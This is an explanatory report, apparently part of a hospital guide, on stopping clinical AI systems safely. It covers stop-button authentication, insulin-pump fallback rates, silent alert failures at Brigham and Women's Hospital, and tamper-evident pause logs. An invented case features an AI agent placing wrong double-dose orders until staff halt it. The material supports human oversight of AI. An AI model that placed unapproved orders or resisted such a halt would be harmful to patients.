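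Manufacturers face the same choice with magnets. A device that does not respond to them is safe from a stray phone, but staff then need programming equipment to stop the shocks. Kreimer and colleagues suggest that Biotronik's delay might be meant to prevent accidental deactivation, though they do not know the reason. If so, the safeguard also locks out the surgical team for several minutes. A hospital that restricts its AI pause in a similar way should at least make sure that the screen describes the restriction and gives staff another way to stop the system.

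### Options for an AI pause control

An AI agent usually runs on a server outside the ward, so staff have no device at the bedside to disable with a magnet. A hospital can still make stopping the agent depend on being on the ward, for example with a wired button at the nurses' station that stops the agent from placing orders for that ward. It could also let staff stop the agent with their ward login, keep a sealed emergency account, or require strong authentication only for remote or system-wide stops.

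The times below are assumptions for a hospital at night, except the last, which comes from the invented overnight case. In that case the agent submitted a wrong order every two minutes, and the table uses the same rate. A hospital should replace the assumptions with times it has measured.

| How staff authorise the stop | Time to stop | Further wrong orders, on average | Who could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
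| Wired button on the ward | 5 seconds | Almost none | Anyone who can reach it |
| Staff badge and PIN at a ward computer | 15 seconds | 0.1 | Anyone with a badge and its PIN |
| Password and hardware key on the ward | 60 seconds | 0.5 | Anyone with both |
| The same, with the key in a locker | 6 minutes | 3 | Anyone with both |
| Sealed emergency account | 5 minutes | 2.5 | Anyone who can open the envelope |
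| Sealed account plus a second approver | 25 minutes | 12.5 | Two people acting together, or one who persuades the other |
| Telephone call to a technician with two-factor login | 8 minutes | 4 | Anyone with the technician's login and key, or a convincing caller |

The button is fastest, but it would save only ten seconds compared with a badge and PIN. With this agent, that would prevent one wrong order in every 12 emergencies. In exchange, the hospital would have to accept that visitors, confused patients and people leaning on the desk would sometimes press it, and the log would show where someone pressed it but not who.

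For an alerting tool, such accidents would do little harm if staff corrected them quickly. Suppose someone needlessly stopped COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis model, for ten minutes once a month in each of its two emergency departments. Each department would lose two hours of alerts a year. If the model saves one life a week, these pauses would lead to about one additional death every 80 years. The harm would be far greater if nobody noticed a pause until the next morning, so a loud, lasting signal that the model is paused is more important than a lock on the button.

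For most AI tools, a badge and PIN are the better choice. They combine something the nurse has with something the nurse knows, so they should meet the guide's requirement for multi-factor authentication, and the log records the nurse's name. The nurse already carries the badge but is unlikely to have a hardware key at hand if it is used only once a year. The control should require the PIN each time someone stops the tool, because otherwise anyone could act in the name of a colleague who had left a computer logged in. Staff who share badges and PINs would defeat this protection, as they do when they share passwords.

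Limiting this control to computers on the ward also protects against remote attacks. In the earlier example of 100 nurses, the danger was that each login could halt a system across the whole hospital. If a nurse's badge and PIN work only at a reader on that nurse's ward, a thief cannot use a stolen PIN from elsewhere and, even on the ward, can stop the system only there. The hospital should tie the control to the badge reader itself, because someone who takes over a ward computer remotely could appear to be sitting at it.

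A sealed emergency account is not used in normal work, and its password is kept in an envelope or a safe. It is too slow to be the first choice but is a good backup if the hospital's login system fails, as long as it does not depend on that system. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) argues that emergency accounts with permanent permissions contribute to the incidents they are meant to solve, and cites a breach at Microsoft in which an attacker used a highly privileged account. It recommends accounts with no permanent permissions, which staff can use only to request temporary access. Several people would have to approve each request, and any use of the account would immediately alert the security team.

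The alert is worth copying, but the approvals would bring back the delay that the account is meant to avoid. A hospital could instead give the account permanent permission only to halt AI systems, not to restart them or read patient data. A thief who opened the envelope could then interrupt care but could not steal records or restart a faulty agent.

Strong authentication makes most sense for remote and system-wide stops. Nobody on the ward can see who is giving a remote order, and a mistaken system-wide stop could affect every patient in the hospital. The delay caused by authentication also matters less if nurses have already paused the agent on the wards where it was doing damage.

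## Automated insulin delivery: what the system does when the algorithm stops

An automated insulin pump is harder to halt safely than an implanted defibrillator, because both too much insulin and too little can kill the patient. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they need a small supply all the time. Too much lowers their blood glucose and may make them lose consciousness. Several hours with none can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore requires manufacturers to plan how treatment will continue safely when the dosing algorithm loses contact with the rest of the system.

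### Sensor, algorithm and pump

A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. The dosing algorithm compares the reading with a target and calculates how much insulin to give. The pump delivers that amount, the patient's glucose responds, and the algorithm uses the next readings to adjust the dose.

Insulin pumps deliver a slow background infusion at a basal rate, and larger single doses called boluses, mostly for meals. The user or a clinician programs a basal rate in advance. While the algorithm runs, it adjusts delivery above or below this preset rate as glucose readings change.

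Insulin delivered under the skin takes time to work and keeps working for hours, so at any moment the patient has some active insulin from the pump that has not yet had its full effect. Stopping the algorithm does not affect this insulin, just as stopping an AI agent does not cancel the orders it has already placed.

Keeping the pump at its last rate is unsafe because the algorithm chose that rate for conditions that may soon pass. If it raised the rate after a large dinner, somebody has to lower it once the patient's glucose falls. Stopping all delivery prevents a further overdose but also cuts off the background supply of insulin. When the FDA authorised the first controller of this kind in December 2019, it listed both dangers, low blood glucose and high blood glucose (including ketoacidosis), as possible results of lost communication between the devices, according to MobiHealthNews.

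### What the rules require

The FDA regulates these algorithms through special controls, which are conditions that every device of a given type must meet. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires the manufacturer to show that safe therapy continues when communication with the sensor or pump fails and when it resumes. Tests must cover what happens when commands, malfunctions or blockages occur during the interruption.

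The rule for controllers does not specify a fallback rate. The matching rule for pumps, the FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022), gives "reverting to a pre-programmed, safe drug delivery rate" as an example of a fallback. A manufacturer could propose something else, but the fallback belongs in the pump because an algorithm that has lost contact with the pump cannot send it a command to slow down. The pump must switch to the preset rate when commands stop arriving.

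These rules deal less well with an algorithm that is connected but sends wrong commands. The pump must continue to operate safely if it receives data outside specified limits, a requirement that should catch a command for 100 units. But a command for 1.4 units an hour to a patient who needs 0.8 is within any reasonable limit, and the pump will carry it out unless someone notices the error and halts the algorithm.

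The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives fuller, non-binding advice. It covers insulin systems and devices that adjust anaesthetics, oxygen or blood pressure drugs in response to patient measurements. It defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. For example, if a sensor disconnects, the device could alert the user and keep delivering the drug at a preset level.

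The FDA took this definition from IEC 60601-1-10, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for closed-loop controllers, and refers manufacturers to the standard's clause on fallback modes. The first edition, *Medical electrical equipment* (IEC, 2007), applies to many types of controller, including neural networks, provided they act on a measurement from the patient. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, the standard requires an alarm system wherever a device needs a fallback. A second edition is in preparation, and the project's official page, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment*, lists a working group draft.

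The final draft of a later amendment, the IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), distinguishes between stopping a drug and controlling it. A pump that only stops an opioid infusion when the patient's oxygen falls too low is not a closed-loop controller under the standard, but a pump that also restarts the infusion when the oxygen recovers is. The second kind is harder to build because it must determine whether the patient is ready for the drug again.

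The definition of a fallback mode does not cover a halt ordered by a person, such as a nurse or patient who distrusts the algorithm even though the device has detected no fault. Insulin systems can handle such a halt with a manual mode. In a clearance letter for the Omnipod 5, a body-worn pump, the FDA (2025) describes a manual mode with the algorithm disabled and an automated mode with it enabled. A hospital buying any dosing device should check that pressing "stop" puts the device in a state as safe as the one it enters after a fault.

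The Omnipod 5 also has an intermediate state. Innolitics, a consultancy that publishes summaries of FDA clearances, explains that the system enters a limited automated mode after 20 minutes without sensor data. In this mode the user gets no more than the preset basal rate. Full automation resumes when the system receives a valid glucose reading.

### Reverting, freezing or stopping

An invented patient shows how much the choice of fallback matters. The preset rate of 0.8 units an hour exactly meets the patient's background need. After dinner, the patient's glucose is 180 mg/dL, and the algorithm is delivering 1.4 units an hour when it halts. The patient also has 1.2 units of active insulin beyond the background need. Each extra unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and each missing unit raises it by the same amount. These assumed figures keep the arithmetic simple and are not a guide to treatment.

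If the pump delivers r units an hour for t hours after the halt, the patient's glucose is heading for

G = 180 − 50 × [1.2 + (r − 0.8) × t]

G is the glucose level the patient would reach once all the insulin had acted. The 1.2 units already active would lower glucose by 60 mg/dL, from 180 to 120, whatever the pump does next. The rest of the formula adds the effect of delivering more or less insulin than the patient needs.

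| Response to the halt | Units per hour | Heading for, after 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert to the preset rate | 0.8 | 120 mg/dL | 120 | 120 |
| Freeze the last rate | 1.4 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Stop delivery | 0 | 160 | 200 | 240 |

Doctors usually treat a glucose level below 70 mg/dL as low. After 1 hour 40 minutes at the frozen rate, the patient is on course to fall below that level, but the glucose meter may still show a safe-looking reading because much of the insulin has yet to act. A patient who checks it and goes back to sleep could be in serious danger later. Stopping delivery causes problems more slowly, but over an eight-hour night the patient would miss 6.4 units of insulin and be on course for 440 mg/dL, with a growing risk of ketoacidosis.

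Reverting looks perfect here only because the example assumes the preset rate is right. The next table compares this case with one in which the patient has an infection and needs 1.4 units an hour, which is why the algorithm had raised the rate. The table uses 250 mg/dL as the level at which the patient must act.

| Response to the halt | Patient needs 0.8 units an hour | Patient needs 1.4 units an hour |
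|---|---|---|
| Revert to the preset rate | Stays on course for 120 mg/dL | Heading above 250 after 4 hours 20 minutes |
| Freeze the last rate | Heading below 70 after 1 hour 40 minutes | Stays on course for 120 |
| Stop delivery | Heading above 250 after 3 hours 15 minutes | Heading above 250 after 1 hour 50 minutes |

When the algorithm halts, it may be unclear which case applies. Reverting is the best choice because its worst result takes the longest to develop. It also leads to high glucose, which a conscious patient can correct with more insulin, whereas freezing the rate may cause low glucose that leaves the patient unable to respond to an alarm.

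The preset rate can still be too high. If the patient's glucose had been 90 mg/dL at the halt, with the same 1.2 units active, it would fall toward 30 mg/dL even at the preset 0.8 units an hour. Stopping delivery for 90 minutes would withhold 1.2 units and bring the eventual level back to 90. The patient should eat some sugar as well, because the insulin already under the skin may act before the pause in delivery makes a difference.

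Temporarily stopping insulin is therefore sometimes the right response, and some devices do little else. The FDA's *Product Classification* has a category for controllers that suspend and resume insulin at set glucose thresholds. The Omnipod 5's limit of "no more than" the preset rate also seems to allow it to give less. But a device without a working sensor has only old readings to use, so any such stop should have a time limit.

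The 20-minute wait before the Omnipod 5 enters its limited mode also looks reasonable on these figures. If a pump continued at 1.4 units an hour for those 20 minutes, the patient would get 0.2 units too many, which would lower glucose by 10 mg/dL. Sensors lose their connection often enough that users would soon learn to ignore alarms if one sounded for every short gap.

### The alarm and the handover

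No preset rate stays right forever, so the patient or a carer has to take over. The fallback determines how long they have. In the example, they must respond to an alarm within about four hours if the system has reverted to a preset rate, but may have less than two hours if insulin delivery has stopped completely.

The FDA recommends that the device notify the user of why it changed mode, which mode it is in and what to do. The fallback must not interfere with a user who wants to take control. Designers should also allow for the time people need to react, their access to the controls and their training. For example, a parent asleep in the next room will take longer to respond than a nurse at the bedside.

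The guidance warns that a closed-loop device can hide a patient's decline by steadily increasing treatment to keep a measurement stable. In the example, the algorithm had been giving the infected patient 75% more insulin than the preset rate, so the patient's glucose might look normal until the algorithm stops. A message that said only "automation off" would omit that increase, which is the most useful fact in the example. Showing the recent doses beside the glucose readings would suggest that the preset rate is now too low.

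Long use of the algorithm makes it harder for users to take over when it stops. The FDA lists loss of skill among the risks of automation, along with too much trust in the device and reduced awareness of the patient's condition. Someone who has relied on an algorithm for five years may have forgotten how to work out a correction dose. The agency recommends that manufacturers test whether users can perform the tasks that a fallback requires. Hospitals have the same reason to practise halting their own AI tools.

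The alarm also has to come from a device that is still working. The FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) for Medtronic's low-glucose prediction software describes an algorithm that has no screen of its own and sends its alerts through the pump or a phone app. If the phone's battery runs out, only the pump can still sound an alarm, so a pump that can do this without the phone is safer, at least for urgent alarms.

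Restarting the algorithm also requires care. Suppose the patient injects two units with an insulin pen while the algorithm is off. On the example's figures, that will lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, but the pump has no record of the injection. When the algorithm restarts, it may therefore treat the same high reading a second time. The FDA recommends that the device prompt the user for any treatment given while the algorithm was off.

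Restarting the algorithm automatically, as the Omnipod 5 does, makes sense when it stopped only because data were missing, since a valid glucose reading fixes that problem. It would be a mistake after someone had stopped the algorithm for giving the wrong doses, because a valid reading does not show that the algorithm now calculates correctly.

Investigators need records from both the controller and the pump to find out what went wrong. Under its special controls, the controller must store the commands it sent, the confirmations it received, malfunctions, alarms and losses of communication. The pump must also record all the drug it delivered. If the controller's log contains a command to reduce the dose and the pump's does not, the command probably did not reach the pump.

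### When the pump itself shut down

A fallback in the pump works only while the pump has power. Tandem Diabetes Care, which made the first authorised controller, learned this in 2024 from a fault in a phone app.

Tandem Diabetes Care's t:connect app links a user's iPhone to the company's t:slim X2 insulin pump. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Tandem Diabetes Care's iPhone app recall* reports that version 2.7 of the app could crash and relaunch automatically. According to Medical Device Network, this caused heavy Bluetooth use, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. The version was available from 12 February to 13 March 2024, and the recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States. By 15 April, the FDA had recorded 224 injuries and no deaths.

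That is about one reported injury for every 383 devices. The true rate could be higher, because some injuries go unreported, or lower, because the pump may not have caused every reported injury. The figure is also a poor measure of the danger of an actual shutdown, since the app presumably never drained the battery for many people who installed it.

The app was not the dosing algorithm, but its failure did more damage than stopping the algorithm should have done. If only the algorithm had stopped, the pump could have continued at the preset rate. Without power, it could not deliver any insulin, which is the case in the "stop delivery" row of the example. According to Fierce Biotech, the pump was designed to warn of a low battery, but a warning helps only if the user notices it and can recharge the pump in time.

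Repairing the app took two attempts. On 26 March Tandem told customers to install version 2.7.1 or later, but in August Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) announced that some were still having early shutdowns after that update. According to the FDA (2024), which put the recall in its most serious class, the company released version 2.8.2 on 20 August, more than six months after the faulty version. If heavy Bluetooth traffic was the cause, disconnecting the phone would presumably have protected the battery in the meantime, pausing only the faulty part while the pump kept running.

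The same weakness can affect software that shares a server. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of MiWaves, an app to help young adults reduce their cannabis use. The decision algorithm ran on the same machine as the software that delivered its messages, and the two programs competed for memory until both crashed. A fallback on that machine would probably have crashed too.

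The remedy in both cases is to set aside the resources the fallback needs. A pump could switch off Bluetooth when its battery runs low and save the remaining charge for delivering insulin at the preset rate and sounding the alarm. A hospital could keep the list of an agent's unfinished orders on a separate system, so that staff can still read it if the agent's server fails.

### Safe states for other clinical AI

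A fallback can be much cruder when mistakes do little harm. Oralytics, another programme described by Ghosh and colleagues, aims to improve tooth brushing among people at risk of dental disease. In a clinical trial, an algorithm used data from an electric toothbrush to decide twice a day whether to send each person a prompt. Sometimes the data did not arrive, for example because the user had docked the toothbrush badly or the wireless connection had failed. The system then chose at random, with equal probability, whether to send a prompt.

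A random choice was acceptable because every option was already part of the trial and a badly timed toothbrushing reminder is harmless. Choosing at random also kept the trial's data complete. Ghosh and colleagues argue that teams should set such rules in advance, because staff who improvise during a failure make inconsistent decisions and often fail to record them.

Using the same method for insulin would be reckless. A pump that gave either nothing or 1.6 units each hour, with equal probability, would average 0.8 units an hour, the correct rate in the first example. But one time in eight it would give 1.6 units in each of the first three hours. By the formula, the patient's glucose would then be heading for zero, which means a severe and possibly fatal low.

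The table below applies this reasoning to the main kinds of clinical AI. The entries for dosing devices and Oralytics reflect existing rules or practice, and the others are proposals.

| System | Safe state after a halt | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | No alerts, with a notice on every chart that they are off; staff rely on routine checks | Staff take the absence of an alert as a sign of low risk |
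| Imaging worklist | Scans marked urgent by the referring doctor come first, then the rest in order of arrival | A critical scan that nobody marked urgent waits longer |
| Note-writing tool | Recording stops; the tool saves the draft and marks it incomplete | The clinician signs a note with part of the consultation missing |
| Agent with half-finished orders | No new actions; a named clinician gets the list of unfinished changes immediately | A patient is left between two treatments, or receives a wrong order placed before the halt |
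| Dosing device | Preset rate or less, with an alarm and a handover to the user | The preset rate is out of date, or the drug already given is too much |
| Oralytics | Random choice among the permitted options | The person gets a less useful prompt, or none |

Leaving an imaging worklist in the order the AI last gave it is the equivalent of freezing the insulin rate. This could easily happen by accident, since switching off the software may not re-sort the list. A scan that a faulty model had wrongly moved to the bottom could then stay there, so the halt should restore the order of arrival for scans already waiting as well as new ones.

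A sepsis alert can stop without a fallback, because a nurse who loses it for an hour still has the patient's temperature, pulse and blood pressure. The danger grows the longer the alert is off, as it does when an insulin pump stops, and the notice on the chart warns staff as the pump's alarm warns its user. A hospital could also prepare a fallback comparable to the pump's preset rate, such as a simple checklist that nurses complete every few hours while the model is off.

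Agents are the most difficult of the hospital systems because they have no neutral rate to return to. Completing an unfinished change might carry out the error that led to the halt, so a clinician has to decide each case. Software can help by listing the most urgent cases first for the clinician, such as a drug that the agent has cancelled but not replaced.

If a dosing device switches to a suitable preset rate and sounds an alarm when it halts, a nurse could reasonably have the authority to stop it without a second approver. The hospital should first halt the device on a test bench to confirm that the preset rate takes over.

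## Alerts that stopped unnoticed at Brigham and Women's Hospital, and what an audit log must record

When a hospital alert stops working, staff see nothing, just as they do when no patient is at risk. An insulin pump, by contrast, sounds an alarm when its algorithm stops. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, one alert stopped firing for more than two years, and another failed for a growing share of patients for about as long. As far as anyone could tell, nobody had meant to switch off either one. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced both failures, along with two others that sent doctors large numbers of needless alerts. These alerts followed fixed rules and did not use AI, but an AI model connected to a health record depends on the same kinds of codes, settings and outside services.

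### Four malfunctions at one hospital

The researchers estimated the size of each failure by comparing the number of alerts that fired with the number expected. They calculated the expected number by fitting a straight-line trend to the daily counts before and after the failure and allowing for quieter weekends.

| Alert | Cause | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
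| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule did not | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing (29%) | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions to the rule | 850 days, from 2009 to 2011 | 176,708 alerts missing | The researchers graphed every alert |
| All reminders | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Users complained immediately |
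| Antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | A drug classification service failed after a server restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users complained almost immediately |

Amiodarone treats irregular heartbeats but can disturb the thyroid, so the hospital wanted patients taking it to have a thyroid test every year. The alert looked for drug code 40 in patients' records. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued. New patients got the new code, but they weren't due for a test until they had taken the drug for a year, so the fault had no effect before then. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code came off the drug. Wright discovered the fault in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the alert and it failed to fire for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next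 day.

The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and saw that the lead test alert for two-year-olds had stopped in 2009 and restarted in 2011. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children. Someone had added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count. The software treated both conditions as false, so the alert could never fire. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working, which probably limited the harm, because a child missed at two could still be flagged at three. The number of children affected was also far smaller than the number of missing alerts, since one alert can fire several times in one visit.

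The upgrade that caused the third malfunction was only meant to clean up the code. It more than tripled the number of reminders, and doctors saw suggestions to order mammograms and Pap smears for a healthy two-month-old boy. The malfunction was obvious, and the hospital fixed it within days.

### Why missing alerts go unreported

To find out whether other hospitals had the same problem, Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software, through a professional mailing list. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 had four or more a year. Twelve reported that someone had enabled or disabled a rule by accident. Officers most commonly learned of malfunctions from users, as 24 reported, while only six had found one by reviewing performance reports. None was totally confident that the hospital would catch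 every malfunction before it reached users.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, and officers with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. But the survey could also understate the problem, because officers might not know about alerts that had failed silently.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017) confirmed the pattern in a larger study, *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. They classified 68 cases from 14 US sites, most of which used commercial health record systems. They collected cases through interviews and an online form, and searched the alert counts of four organisations for faults that nobody had reported.

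| Question | Cases out of 68 |
|---|---|
| What caused it? | Rule built wrongly 14; rule designed wrongly 11; new code or term 10; defect in the record software 10; error in moving rules between computer systems 7; changed values or units 6; outside service 4; text that did not match the rule 3; accidental switching on or off 2; shared component changed 1 |
| How did someone find it? | User's report 37; alert counts 17; reasons users gave for overriding the alert 5; testing 5; other 4 |
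| When did it start? | At launch 37; later 31 |
| What did the alert do? | Fired when it should not 33; failed to fire 18; gave the wrong text or advice 14; slowed the record 3 |

Silent failures make up 18 of the 68 cases, or about a quarter. The true share is probably higher, because users were much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. At one hospital, an outside service that checked whether scans were appropriate stopped sending its results for four days. It normally produced more than 1,000 alerts a day, yet nobody complained, and an automatic monitor caught the failure.

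Another hospital switched its flu vaccination alert on by hand each year when the vaccine arrived. In two years the employee responsible was on leave, and the alert stayed off all season. A paused AI system could stay off in the same way if only one person is expected to restart it. Each pause therefore needs a review time and a deputy who gets the reminder if the person responsible is away.

### Making silence visible

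The simplest monitor counts alerts and warns someone when the count drops to zero. How long it should wait depends on how often the alert normally fires. If alerts arrive independently at an average of λ a day, the chance of seeing none in t days is

P = e^(−λt)

At 1,000 alerts a day, the average is about 42 an hour, so one daytime hour without an alert is enough to raise the alarm. An alert that fires twice a day on average has a 13.5% chance of not firing on a given day and a 0.25% chance of not firing for three days in a row. A hospital with 200 such alerts and a three-day limit would get a false alarm roughly every other day. A five-day limit would reduce this to about one every 110 days, but staff would notice a real failure two days later.

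This monitor would not have caught the amiodarone fault, because that alert never stopped completely. A better check for gradual failures is a test patient who should always trigger the alert. The Brigham discovered its fault this way by accident, and a hospital could run the same test every day. The test should enter the drug afresh each time, as a doctor would, because a test patient set up before November 2009 would have kept drug code 40, and the alert would have kept firing for that patient while it failed for new ones. Wright and colleagues recommend testing existing rules as well as new ones after any change to decision support or major software upgrade, and having someone other than a rule's author do the testing.

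For an AI model, the test result should also determine what staff see. A status light that indicates only whether the alert is switched on would have shown the lead alert as "on" for all 850 days. The screen should show "running" only if the last test succeeded, "paused" if someone has ordered a halt, and "not working" if the test failed without such an order. Clinicians can then fall back on their own checks when the screen shows "paused" or "not working", and the technical team knows to investigate when it shows "not working".

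### What a pause record should contain

The researchers had difficulty reconstructing what had happened to the lead alert. Engineers at the Brigham were supposed to describe every rule change in a database separate from the editing software, but that database contained no change to the lead rule since 2006. The researchers then found a little-known automatic log in the source code. It suggested that someone had edited the rule around the right dates, but because of a fault in the logging software, they could not recover the sequence of edits. They finally had the hospital restore old backup tapes and compared the rule before and after the change, but they still could not establish why someone had made it.

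A pause control should therefore record its own use automatically. If staff have to open a second program and describe what they did, some will forget, especially at night. The software can fill in most of the record, and staff can add the rest once the system has stopped.

The table shows a completed record for the invented overnight case, in which an agent submitted double doses from 02:00 and a technician halted it at 02:27. The example assumes that the hospital lets one technician act alone.

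| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by | Emergency doctor, user 2041, by telephone | Technician |
| Approved by | IT technician, user 0317; no second approver required | Software |
| Proof of identity | Password and hardware key, remote login | Software |
| System and version | Medication agent 5.2, installed at 00:00 | Software |
| Scope | All functions, whole hospital | Software |
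| Reason | "Doses are twice what they should be and no doctor approved them" | Technician |
| Time requested | 02:19 | Technician |
| Time effective | 02:27; last order received at 02:26 | Health record |
| Patients affected | 14 orders for 12 patients; list held in the health record | Health record, checked by the doctor |
| Work in progress | One change of blood thinner: old drug cancelled, new one not ordered | Software, checked by the doctor |
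| Fallback started | 02:31; doctors enter all orders, and wards hold medicines ordered since 02:00 | Emergency doctor |
| Restart allowed by | Chief medical officer and head of IT, two days later at 16:40 | Software, as a new entry |

The two times show that the halt took eight minutes from the doctor's call. If the log held only the time the technician pressed the button, a reviewer would think the hospital had reacted at once. An agent may keep working for a while after the control marks it as paused, so the effective time should come from the health record, which shows when the last order arrived.

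The version number shows that the trouble started with the midnight update, and other hospitals can use it to check whether they have the same version. The software should store the list of unfinished work and also send it straight to the doctor.

Some of these facts will change. By morning, the doctor may discover that the agent affected a thirteenth patient. The hospital should add the correction as a new entry and keep the original figure, since a reviewer may need to know what the doctor believed at 02:31.

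Xu and colleagues propose that repeated overrides, falling performance or safety events in the log could also trigger a suspension automatically. In that case, the "requested by" field should contain the rule and its version, and the reason field should contain the measurement that crossed the limit.

### How a log reveals tampering

A technician who took too long to halt the agent might be tempted to change the times afterwards. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. Each entry in the log stores a hash, the short code that changes when the data do, calculated from the entry itself and the hash before it:

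h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

Here H is the hash function, entry(i) is the i-th entry and h(i) is its hash. Because each hash depends on the one before, changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one.

In a toy version, each entry is a time written as a number, so 02:19 becomes 219. Each hash is the remainder after adding the previous hash to the entry, squaring the sum and dividing by 997. The chain starts from zero, so the first hash is the remainder of 219² = 47,961, which is 105. The second entry is 227, so the second hash is the remainder of (105 + 227)² = 110,224, which is 554.

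Suppose the technician changes the recorded time of the halt from 02:27 to 02:21, so that the halt seems to have taken two minutes instead of eight.

| Entry | True time | True hash | Time after tampering | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Doctor requests the pause | 02:19 | 105 | 02:19 | 105 |
| 2. Agent halts | 02:27 | 554 | 02:21 | 594 |
| 3. Two managers allow the restart | 16:40 | 120 | 16:40 | 771 |

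If the technician changes only the time, the stored hash of 554 no longer matches the entry. A more careful forger would recalculate both later hashes, and the log would then look consistent. The hospital must therefore keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the forger cannot reach. If an outside auditor has 120 on file and the log now ends in 771, someone has changed the log.

The toy function would be useless in practice because it has only 499 possible results. Changing the halt time to 12:24 would leave the hash at 554, since 1,224 is 997 more than 227. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2^256 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same hash. The US certification rules for health records, in *45 C.F.R. § 170.210*, set a standard for hashing at least as strong as SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256.

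The outside copy also reveals missing entries at the end of the log. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain ending in 554, and only the auditor's copy of the third hash, 120, shows that an entry is missing. The copy protects only entries made before it was sent, so if the hospital sends the latest hash once a day, a forger has up to a day to rewrite new entries undetected. Pauses are rare enough that the software could send the hash after each one. The hash reveals nothing about patients, so the recipient could be an auditor or even another hospital.

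### What an intact log cannot prove

A hash chain protects an entry whether or not it is true. If the technician enters the false time of 02:21 in the first place, the chain will preserve it. The same applies to a false reason, or to a pause that one nurse orders with a colleague's badge and PIN. Independent records can expose some of these false entries. For example, the telephone system logs when the doctor called, and the health record shows when the last order arrived.

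Events that never enter the log are a bigger problem. If the Brigham had protected its change database with a hash chain, every check would have passed even though the database contained nothing about the lead rule. To detect unrecorded changes, a hospital could have software add a hash of each model's live settings to the log every night. If the hash changes from one night to the next and no entry explains why, somebody has changed the model without recording it. A missing nightly entry also shows that something in the logging has broken.

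Even then, someone who controls both the AI system and its log could feed the log false information. Checks by a separate system, run by different people, are the best defence, but small hospitals may not have enough staff for that.

The sector guide calls for immutable logs, but a hash chain only makes tampering detectable. To meet the guide's wording, a hospital should also keep the log on write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting an entry until a set period has passed.

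### US rules on audit logs

Two sets of federal rules apply to audit logs in US hospitals, and neither was written with AI pauses in mind. The first, the HIPAA Security Rule, requires hospitals to record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses electronic patient information (eCFR, *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*). That covers most clinical AI, since it reads patients' charts. Hospitals must also give each user a unique name or number and protect patient information from improper alteration.

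The rule does not specify which events to log, as d3rx's *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))* points out, so a hospital could comply without recording who paused a model or why. Electronic checks that nobody has altered patient information are "addressable", meaning a hospital may use a reasonable alternative or document why it does not need them. The pending revision would make all addressable measures mandatory, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*.

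The audit provision does not set a retention period either. Another section of the Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.316, requires hospitals to keep their security policies and any required records of actions for six years. Whether that requirement covers every line of a raw log is debatable. A pause record is short and could matter in a lawsuit or investigation, so hospitals should keep it for at least six years, or longer if state law requires longer retention of medical records.

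The second set of rules covers the certification of health record software. It applies to developers, but 99% of hospitals reported having certified software in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC, the federal health IT office, runs the certification programme, and its criteria are much more specific than HIPAA. ONC's *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information* requires logging to be on by default and allows only a limited set of users to turn it off. The software must not be able to change, overwrite or delete log entries, and it must be able to detect whether anyone has altered the log, for example by using a hash chain.

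ONC's *Auditable events and tamper-resistance* (2025) also requires certified software to record whether the audit log is switched on, unless no user can disable it. Under ONC's guidance on the criterion, the log must capture changes to users' privileges, including revoked privileges and disabled accounts. So if a hospital stops an AI agent by disabling its account in the health record, a certified record should log that automatically. It would not necessarily log a pause made in the vendor's own software, or show what the agent had left unfinished.

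The criteria focus on patients' charts. ONC wants the log to let investigators reconstruct the sequence of changes to a chart, but editing an alert rule does not change a chart. The Brigham's health record was federally certified under the rules of the time, yet its log of rule changes did not work. A hospital should therefore ask its vendor whether the log includes changes to models, thresholds and alert rules.

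In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists the criteria on auditable events and audit reports among the 34. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective on 28 December 2026, removed only 14 and kept all those on privacy and security, including the audit criteria. ONC may still remove them, because it intends to reconsider its approach to privacy and security certification in future rules, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

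The same rule removed requirements for developers of predictive tools to manage risks and to support access to information about how each tool was built. Hospitals that want this information will have to ask for it in their contracts. An earlier rule will extend the audit criteria to certified decision support modules from 1 January 2028, according to a fact sheet posted by Alabama HIMSS, a chapter of a health IT association. The final rule kept the framework for applying privacy and security criteria, so that date appears to remain in effect.

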